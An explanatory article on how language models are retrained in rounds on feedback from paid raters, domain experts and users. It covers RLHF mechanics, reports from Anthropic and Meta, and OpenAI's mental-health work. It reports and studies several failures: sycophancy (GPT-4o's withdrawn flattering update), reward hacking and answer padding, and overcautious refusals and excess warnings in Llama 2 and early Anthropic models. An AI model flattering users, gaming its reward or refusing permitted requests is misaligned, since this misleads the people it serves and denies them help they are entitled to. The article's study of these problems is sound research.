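# Retraining language models in rounds on expert and user feedback

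## How a feedback loop retrains a language model

Developers of AI chat assistants retrain them repeatedly. A company releases a version, collects judgments of its answers from paid raters, specialists such as doctors, and users, then trains and releases a new version based on those judgments. Anthropic reported running such a loop weekly as early as 2022. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition November 2026), leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training as of 2026. Developers hope a model retrained this way will keep up with what people want. But people can like an answer that doesn't help them, so it is an open question whether the loop moves a model toward what its users need or only toward what they approve of.

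### From predicted text to an assistant

A developer first trains a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). When someone types a question at this stage, the model just continues the text. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the same model further, gave only the name and the dates in office.

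*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch. Training has pushed the model toward likely text, but the user wants something done, and for most requests nobody can express what the user wants as a formula. Post-training is all the training that turns the text predictor into an assistant.

Retraining usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or a stronger model write example answers, and training adjusts the model to predict those answers token by token. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for this stage in 2022, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them machine-written. Imitating examples teaches the model the form of a good answer, but not which of two decent answers is better or which plausible but bad answers to avoid.

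Judgments supply that. Most developers ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten, because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, point out, people struggle to put an accurate number on an answer and find it easier to pick the better of two. Training on such choices goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Developers also train on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. That stage needs nobody's opinion.)

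### Turning comparisons into a score

Nobody can sit beside the model during training and judge the millions of answers it tries out. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It reads a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The usual link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

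P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers score the same, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, developers show it pairs of answers from which a person has already chosen the better one, and minimize the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and the same gap in the wrong direction adds 1.31, so wrongly ranked pairs change the model's parameters the most.

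Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them. An answer with a high score is therefore better than its rivals but may still be bad. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since every option may have been wrong. A single number also hides disagreement. A 73% preference could come from a crowd that leans slightly one way, or from a large group and a small group with strong, opposing preferences.

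With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy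 from collapsing to a few high-scoring answers.

The penalty weight β strongly affects how far training moves the model. In the exact solution to this problem, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). If one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Lambert adds that the reference can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If each round uses the previous release as its reference, reaches the best policy, and keeps the same reward model, ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

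Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Because the reward determines the best policy, developers can work backwards and replace the reward with the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. They put this ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the assistant to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

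### One round, from use to release

An invented company runs an assistant, now in its seventh version, that answers questions about medicines. A man on blood-pressure tablets asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the assistant shows him two draft answers. Draft A says yes, at the normal dose, with food. Draft B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with some blood-pressure tablets, strain the kidneys, and it suggests taking paracetamol instead and talking to the pharmacist. He picks A, which is shorter and is the answer he was hoping for.

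The company stores his choice. It also stores thumbs-up clicks, corrections, edits and return visits, which count as user signals if someone reads them as judgments of an answer. It removes names from the conversations, then sends several thousand to paid raters and a few hundred difficult ones to pharmacists. The pharmacists compare drafts and write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. The criteria are whether the answer names the interaction, offers a safer choice, and says when to see a doctor.

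Next, the company converts all this feedback into pairs of chosen and rejected answers, or into scores. For the ibuprofen question, it has a user's vote for A and a pharmacist's vote for B. Someone has to decide which vote to include in the data, or how much weight to give each. The next version's advice depends on that decision, but the formulas above have no term for it.

The company then refits the reward model and trains version 7 into version 8. Before release, it tests version 8 on questions it had held back, asks pharmacists to compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and checks that the new version hasn't lost older abilities. It may then run an A/B test, assigning a small share of users at random to version 8 and comparing their ratings and return visits with everyone else's. If the results are good, the company releases version 8 to all users and uses its answers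 in the next round.

Rounds are less orderly in practice. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and developers may have to throw out much of the early data. They hope to see improvement by week four or five. A small contract of this kind costs about $500,000.

### Why feedback ages

The company learns something about version 7 from the choice between drafts A and B. If version 8 no longer writes anything like draft A, the comparison is of little further use. Worse, the reward model was trained only on answers of the old kind, so its scores for the new kind are extrapolations. Training then pushes the language model toward whichever answers the reward model happens to score too high.

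Training can shift a model far from its starting point. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 experiments, in which the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. Across a 200-token answer, a change of about 13% per token is enough to produce that ratio. No fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand will cover the answers the trained model ends up writing. *RLHF Workflow* therefore alternates between training and collecting comparisons. Each round updates the policy on everything collected so far, has the updated policy write pairs of answers, gets those pairs judged, and adds them to the data for the next round.

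On-policy data is feedback on answers written by the version now in training. Lambert uses the term slightly more loosely, for answers from the current family of models, and considers such data particularly important for RLHF, while admitting that there is little documentation.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that training a model on its own fresh answers does not always work best. They trained three small open models with DPO, using either the model's own answers or a fixed public dataset, with a preference model in place of human judges. Llama-3's win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose 9.5 points with its own answers and 3.1 with the fixed set. Zephyr's rose only 5.6 points with its own answers and 12.7 with the fixed set. But after one round on the fixed set, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more of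 the fixed set. The third model, Phi-2, got slightly worse when first trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model early in the process needs variety, which its own answers lack, and that a model further along needs quality. An assistant already in public use has had a lot of post-training, so it is probably more like Llama-3 than Phi-2, and the usual argument for fresh feedback applies to it.

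Feedback also becomes outdated for reasons outside the model. Medical guidance changes, and so does what people want. Preference drift is any change over time in what people want from a model, including change caused by using the model.

### Who gives the judgments

Paid raters, domain experts and users differ in what they cost and in what they are in a position to notice.

| Source | Cost per judgment | Knowledge | Volume | What they can see |
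|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | About $1 to over $10, by Lambert's estimate for human preference data | General, plus the developer's written instructions | Tens of thousands or more | The text of the answers, nothing that happens afterwards |
| Domain experts | Usually higher, and their time is scarce | Professional knowledge of the subject | Often hundreds or thousands | Errors and omissions that a layperson would miss |
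| Users | Close to nothing | Their own situation, seldom the subject | Potentially millions | Whether the answer fitted their need and, sometimes, how things turned out |

In the invented case, the man knows how bad his knee is and what else he has tried, and the pharmacist knows about kidneys. A paid rater without medical training may know none of this, and may well prefer whichever draft reads better.

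User signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Lambert lists a request for a new answer, a closed tab and an angry message among the signs of how good a reply was, but a closed tab can also mean that the user got what they came for. Users almost always rate answers to their own questions, while paid raters can judge answers to other people's. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

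Because human judgment is expensive, developers increasingly supplement it with AI judges, which can apply an expert's rubric to any number of answers. Lambert puts the cost of one AI judgment at under a cent and offers the rule of thumb that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data is consistent with a lot of bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but does not reduce bias. The rule seems to understate the bias in user feedback, however. A million clicks will average out many careless ones, but not a preference for reassurance that most of the users share.

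### Approval and interests

A user's approval is how they rate an answer, while their interests are what benefits them, judged with fuller knowledge or over a longer time. The man with the sore knee approved of draft A, but draft B served his interests better. Feedback works only because the two usually agree.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues argue that current training methods treat approval in the moment as a reliable sign of long-term benefit, an assumption that fails in predictable places. Tools that save effort earn good ratings at once, while any loss of skill shows up much later. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which productivity rose early on but expertise gradually eroded. They caution that training methods are only one cause among several. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI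 relationships* (2025) gives a measured example. Over a month, conversations with an AI tuned to seek a relationship made people feel about 2.5 percentage points better in the moment than conversations with one tuned to avoid it, but did not improve their long-term wellbeing.

Sycophancy, the best-known form of the problem, is agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of truth or of their own good. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave each participant one of several versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user pushed back with wrong answers on a test of truthfulness, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%. But across two studies with about 400 people in all, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. Versions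 told to flatter were rated no higher than the default, and the emails that participants wrote with the assistant's help did not differ measurably in quality between versions.

Measuring interests directly is harder. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for well-being, proposes tracking delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals instead of the user's verdict at the end of a turn. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) uses an easier method, asking expert raters to rank pieces of advice by their likely long-term benefit. That ranking is still a forecast, and experts can be wrong about what a particular person values. *Position* allows for this by letting the assistant raise objections and the user overrule them.

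A loop can also go wrong before the difference between approval and interests matters. Overoptimization means training so hard on an imperfect measure of quality that the model's score rises while its quality falls. Unlike a model that overfits by memorizing its training examples, an overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score is the wrong target. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. One of Lambert's examples is a model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

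Anthropic's researchers tested for overoptimization in 2022 by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained the assistant against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. According to Lambert, after roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer produced gains on the second. This check catches errors specific to one reward model, but not a preference for flattery among the raters, because both halves of the data would contain it.

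Fresh feedback in every round corrects the reward model's errors in predicting approval, because people see the odd new answers and mark them down. That doesn't work when people sincerely prefer the answer that serves them worse, so this problem needs a different remedy. Fresh feedback repeats the preference, and a more accurate reward model learns it more faithfully. The risk is a practical one, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

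Different kinds of evidence on these loops answer different questions. Developers' reports show that repeated rounds run at scale and improve the measures the developers chose. Studies with domain experts can show whether answers improve by professional standards, usually on a limited set of questions. Experiments on logged conversations show how much a model can learn from what users do without being asked for feedback, and live A/B tests show how real users respond to the retrained model, mostly over days or weeks. In a simulation, the researcher knows what the simulated users need and can see when their approval diverges from it, though the users are artificial. The GPT-4o case provides a developer's account of one failure. Studies of users test whether people's ratings match what is good for them and whether what they want changes with use. Theory can predict what a loop would do under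 stated assumptions, including when the loop has partly shaped the preferences it follows.

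## What developers report from repeated rounds of paid ratings

The most detailed public accounts of repeated rating and retraining come from Anthropic and Meta and date from 2022 to 2024. Both companies paid people to compare answers, retrained the model on the comparisons, and then had raters judge the new model. In reports from 2025 and 2026, machines do more of the grading.

### Anthropic's weekly retraining

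In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model about any text task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic collected 44,000 comparisons with its starting model and another 52,000 with a version that usually wrote 16 answers and showed the one an early reward model scored highest.

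The loop ran for about five weeks. Roughly once a week, Anthropic trained a new reward model and a new policy on the data collected so far, gave the policy to the workers, and added their comparisons to the data. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons, less than a fifth of all the helpfulness comparisons.

Anthropic adopted the weekly schedule because its reward model predicted workers' choices well for ordinary answers but less reliably among the best ones. The researchers blamed a shortage of data, as the starting model had seldom written excellent answers for workers to compare. A policy trained to score highly writes many more of them, giving workers more to compare. But reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, so Anthropic deployed several versions at once to keep some variety.

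To compare versions, workers chatted with two models at the same time. Anthropic converted the win rates into Elo scores, the scale that chess uses to rank players. If one model leads another by Δ points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. One point on the reward model's scale equals about 174 Elo points.

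The iterated model earned higher Elo scores than the static one, which Anthropic had trained only on the two earlier sets of data. But the iterated model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained one model on the 44,000 comparisons collected with the starting model and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three phases, keeping all other settings identical. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

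This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of worse ones. It is weaker evidence about the weekly schedule, because half of the newer data in the mixture came from picking the best of several answers, which doesn't require retraining the assistant. Researchers can separate the effects of one-off and repeated collection more cleanly with simulated raters.

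Even after weeks of fresh feedback, the reward model's score could not replace the workers' judgments: Anthropic found that the Elo scores it predicted during training were well above those the workers' choices produced. Much of the gap came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the workers talked with the new models from start to finish. Bai and colleagues attribute the rest to errors in the reward model and to the assumption that preferences can be added along a single scale. If A beats B by two points and B beats C by two, A does not necessarily beat C by four.

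Asking people also didn't settle whether an answer was true. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. On a separate set of test pairs, an earlier reward model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. More rounds with the same workers would probably not have fixed this, which is one reason developers also pay specialists such as clinicians.

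The instructions to raters caused a different problem. Workers testing for harm had to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a dangerous request. Some early versions recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

### Llama 2: a million comparisons and a lost skill

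A year later, Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale. Its report *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of comparisons, 1,418,091 in all, and five successive versions of the chat model. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta took on more raters and they got quicker. Raters wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, and marked how much better the one they preferred was. Meta collected new data before each retraining for much the same reason as Anthropic.

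Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best answers sampled from the version before. The models improved overall, but version 3 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines in poems, which Meta's researchers found by reading the outputs. From then on they also trained on the top answers from all earlier rounds, and they report, without figures, that this solved the problem.

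Better models also made the raters' work harder. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal rose sharply. Meta's final reward model for helpfulness matched the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible, close to the 50% expected by chance. A comparison from a late round therefore tends to be less useful for training the reward model than one from an early round. Meta asked for harder prompts as the rounds went on, which can make differences easier to see but also makes ratings from different weeks difficult to compare.

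Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models placed Llama 2 ahead on both helpfulness and safety after version 3. Meta acknowledged that these models might favor Llama 2, so it also used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge. The lead shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters then compared the largest Llama 2 with ChatGPT for helpfulness on a different set of prompts. Llama 2 won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is close to an even match. Relying only on the scores used in training would have overstated Llama 2's advantage, though the different prompts may explain part of the drop.

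Meta also measured safety without relying on raters' preferences. Testers tried to provoke harmful answers, and Meta counted how many successful prompts each person found per hour. For the smallest model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta admits that the safety training sometimes went too far, and the model refused reasonable requests or added too many warnings to its answers.

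### Llama 3: old judgments for one purpose, new ones for another

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training at Meta. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons of answers and retrained the reward model on them. It then sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the language model on the kept answers along with other examples. Each round ended with direct preference optimization.

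Meta trained its reward model on every comparison collected up to that point, but used mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimization. A plausible explanation is that a reward model has to learn what people like, and old comparisons still carry that information. Direct preference optimization works on the particular answers in the data, so it would gain little from answers the model no longer writes.

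Raters could also edit the winning answer or tell the model how to improve it, which produced a ranking of three answers with the edited one on top. Editing lets raters ask for something the models haven't already written, which an ordinary comparison doesn't allow. Meta dropped pairs that raters found similar and made the prompts harder after each round.

Meta corrected some faults without relying on raters. In the early rounds, when most of the training data was already machine-written, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in the data and wrote rules to filter or rebalance it. Training Meta's largest model on its own programming answers did not improve it and sometimes made it worse, so Meta ran the code and kept only the dialogues that passed every check.

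### What remains of human ratings in 2025 and 2026

Current training combines several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human preferences, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics that a language model applies. Developers differ widely in how much they still rely on human preferences.

Apple relies heavily on paid ratings. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes collecting a large volume of preference data on text and images to train a reward model for general helpfulness. Mathematics and science questions get a rule-based check of the answer instead. In human evaluations, the model trained this way beat the version with only supervised fine-tuning in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner.

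Cohere, which sells models to businesses, also had human raters compare its model with GPT-4o before and after a final "polishing" stage of training. According to *Command A* (2025), the model's results improved substantially after this stage. Raters especially liked how the finished model followed requests about format and style, which are easy to see in the text.

Nvidia trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with a reward model, which learned from synthetic safety data and existing collections of preferences, including votes from Arena. Visitors to the Arena website compare the answers of different models. Some of the judgments still come from people, but most presumably concern answers that models other than Nemotron wrote.

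DeepSeek has reduced its use of human ratings more than the other developers. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it gave up the conventional reward model and the extensive human annotation behind it. On tasks that no program can check, the model grades answers itself using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it both to answer and to grade. The company reports superior performance with a minimal set of human annotations. This saves a great deal of money, but a model that grades its own answers may have the same misconceptions when grading as when answering, and there are fewer human judgments to reveal them.

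It is hard to establish how often developers now update their models on new human ratings. Lambert describes many rounds of training as normal, but no leading developer seems to have published a recent schedule to compare with the weekly batches of 2022 and 2023. The question has also become less clear-cut, because a model can go through thousands of updates without any new human ratings. In Apple's system, one group of machines writes and scores answers while another updates the model, and the first group loads the new version whenever one is ready. The answers are always recent, but the human judgments behind the reward model's scores date from the last collection or earlier.

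### How much the ratings can tell a developer

Raters often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Apple found that graders' preferences differed on 20–30% of its data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, preference comparisons typically have no true label, because people can legitimately want different things. A developer therefore can't easily tell a careless rater from one with unusual tastes.

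People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a fixed probability of preferring one answer in a pair and chooses independently each time, even a reward model with those exact probabilities would predict only about 80% of individual choices correctly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some of a reward model's apparent errors are noise in the ratings.

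Developers reduce the noise by choosing which raters and prompts to use. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback, OpenAI picked raters who tended to agree with one another, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Apple chose prompts on which its preference labels and helpfulness ratings were most consistent, and overall satisfaction in human tests rose by 1.3–2.0%. Such selection gives the reward model a clearer signal, but it probably also gives less weight to subjective questions, where users' needs are likely to differ most.

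Comparisons between rounds have another weakness, because other things change along with the model. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of workers changed during the project and probably got better, which makes it harder to judge the weekly loop. Meta's raters grew in number and experience while their prompts became harder. Apart from Anthropic's test with equal amounts of data, these accounts give little evidence to separate the effect of repeating the loop from the effects of more data, better methods and different people. The developers also chose the test questions, hired the judges and decided which results to publish about their own products.

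Most importantly, the ratings came from paid workers rather than users. *Llama 2* notes that its roughly 4,000 test prompts did not cover real-world use and included no programming or reasoning, and that raters judged only the final answer in a conversation. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers at first supplied about 80% of the data. They were paid to think of things to ask and seldom had to rely on the answers.

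## Studies of feedback from domain experts

Because specialists are scarce and expensive, research on their feedback is mostly about how to get more useful feedback from a few experts and how much those experts agree.

### From an expert's judgment to a reward

Experts can write ideal answers, which the developer uses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. They can also rate or compare the model's own answers, as paid raters do. Either way, a pharmacist, for example, can cover only a handful of questions in an hour. If the pharmacist writes a rubric instead, a language model can apply those criteria to thousands of answers. Experts also help define what counts as a bad answer, and those definitions shape the examples, ratings and rubrics that follow.

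In the invented ibuprofen case, draft A simply approved the normal dose, while draft B gave a warning, a safer painkiller and a referral to the pharmacist. Suppose a third draft, C, warns the man and tells him to ask his doctor, but offers no other painkiller. The company's pharmacists write a rubric with four criteria, and a language model applies it:

| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
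|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sends him to a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Approves the normal dose without a warning | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −4 | 10 | 7 |
| Score (total divided by the 10 points available) | | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The developer can use these scores directly as rewards. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training depends on each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The average here is 0.43, so A has an advantage of −0.83, B of +0.57 and C of +0.27. Training makes A less likely and the other two more likely, especially B.

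Anything missing from the rubric has no effect on the reward. A draft that put the warning after six paragraphs about kidneys would still get full marks. Longer answers are also more likely to meet a criterion, so a model may learn to pad its answers.

### OpenAI's work on mental health

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company had already worked with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for long conversations, and said it was looking for better ways to tell whether answers prove useful over time, since a user's first reaction can be misleading. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, on October 3.

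The process had five steps. OpenAI first mapped the kinds of harm that might occur, then looked for them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside specialists reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrained the model and changed the product, for example by adding reminders to take breaks. Finally, it measured the results and revised the work where necessary.

OpenAI wrote its definitions into detailed guides that it calls taxonomies. They describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for instance, separates healthy use from signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance.

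More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, out of a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Between them they did all the jobs described above: they wrote ideal answers, analyzed and rated the model's answers, and advised on the overall approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the new model with older ones. OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

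| Area | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Compliant answers on hard test cases, August → October GPT-5, as scored by a model | Fewer non-compliant answers in real use, compared with August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

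The automated scores improved far more than the clinicians' ratings. On severe symptoms, non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while clinicians saw 39% fewer undesired answers. The two comparisons use different older models, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models had handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). A new model would probably do better on such cases even if it were no better overall, because its own failures would be on other questions. The automated grader also applied the same kind of policy that had guided the training. For both reasons, the clinicians' ratings are more trustworthy than the automated scores.

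The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes-or-no ratings. OpenAI also reports only relative drops, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad answers in 100 to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

All of these figures measure how well answers comply with OpenAI's own definitions, mostly on hard cases that it selected. None measures what happened to users, such as whether a person in crisis called a helpline or got better. Even the figures from real use only count answers, and OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can shift the numbers a lot. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would still be about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users.

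### Outside tests and what happened to patients

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study by other researchers, tested three versions of ChatGPT in late August 2025, about five weeks before the update. Each version received the same 158 prompts, half of which contained psychotic symptoms, and clinicians rated the 474 answers blind. The odds of a less appropriate answer were about 26 times higher for psychotic prompts than for control prompts with the free version, and about nine times higher with the paid version of GPT-5. According to JAMA Network, which published the study in 2026, people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor, which would make the weakness of the free version worse.

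Later tests suggest that OpenAI's newer models do better. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation and had human raters judge the replies. GPT-4o was in the high-risk group and GPT-5.2 Instant in the safer one. As the conversation got longer, the risky models tended to get worse, while the safer ones intervened more firmly. *DelusionEval* (2026) replays parts of real users' conversations. On its three measures of relationship behavior, GPT-5.4 had rates of 0.9%, 21.1% and 10.2%, against 13.4%, 50.0% and 42.1% for GPT-4o. Much else changed between these models, so the improvement can't all be due to the clinicians' work.

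Tests by outside researchers don't always reproduce what users experience. Researchers usually access a model through its API, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people talk to chatbots in an app or on a website. The study compared the two kinds of access using 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

There is much less evidence about patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the health records of a large US medical setting for cases in which a chatbot had made psychosis worse. Such cases were most common among people having their first episode. Many occurred after the release of GPT-4o, though the researchers say their design cannot establish causation. They found such cases in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis and consider this consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible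 signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures aren't really comparable, because one counts diagnosed patients and the other counts messages. Clinicians also don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the records probably miss cases.

OpenAI has since made its own tests more realistic by simulating users who respond to what the model says over a long conversation (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI still measures the share of messages that comply with its policies.

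### HealthBench and where its scores stand

OpenAI's mental-health tests follow the method of HealthBench, its public test of health answers. HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations, and physicians wrote rubrics to score the replies. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), these physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by June 2026, and their feedback goes into rubrics and other criteria for evaluating models.

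The original HealthBench is now of little use for comparing the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 in September 2026, against 56.5 for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI believes the test is nearing a "noise ceiling", where noise hides real differences between models. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which covers the ways clinicians use a chatbot. On that test, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra 64.7.

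These scores are corrected for length, because otherwise a model could raise its score just by writing more. HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by 3.5 points. GPT-5.5's answers were longer, which lowered its score by 5.4 points.

Models now outscore doctors on this test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives a score of 43.7 for answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians compare answers directly, across 3,500 reviews. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality they considered, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. The models' lead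 therefore doesn't come only from the rubric, which could be unfair to doctors because they may leave out points that they consider obvious or distracting. Both methods evaluate the text of an answer, not its effect on a patient.

A high overall score is also weak evidence of how well a model performs in any one specialty. In *Performance evaluations of ChatGPT models for clinical applications in psychiatry*, Smith, Grana and colleagues (2026) found that only 147 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations were about psychiatry.

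### When experts and lay people judge the same answers

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared experts with lay people and with a model as judges of model answers. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians judged the diet answers, and ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers. Ten lay people per subject and GPT-4 judged the same answers. These models are old, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

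| How often they preferred the same answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Disagreement among the experts explains only part of GPT-4's low agreement with them. If all experts side with the majority equally often and depart from it independently, a 73% agreement rate between two experts implies that each sides with the majority about 84% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's answer would then agree with individual experts about 84% of the time, well above GPT-4's rate. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by only four points.

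Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models side with lay people because developers train them mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, a developer who replaces human raters with a model judge may still be getting lay opinion, at a lower cost. However, the study compared lay people and experts only with GPT-4, not with each other. The rates in the table are consistent with lay people and experts agreeing anywhere from about 40% to 84% of the time.

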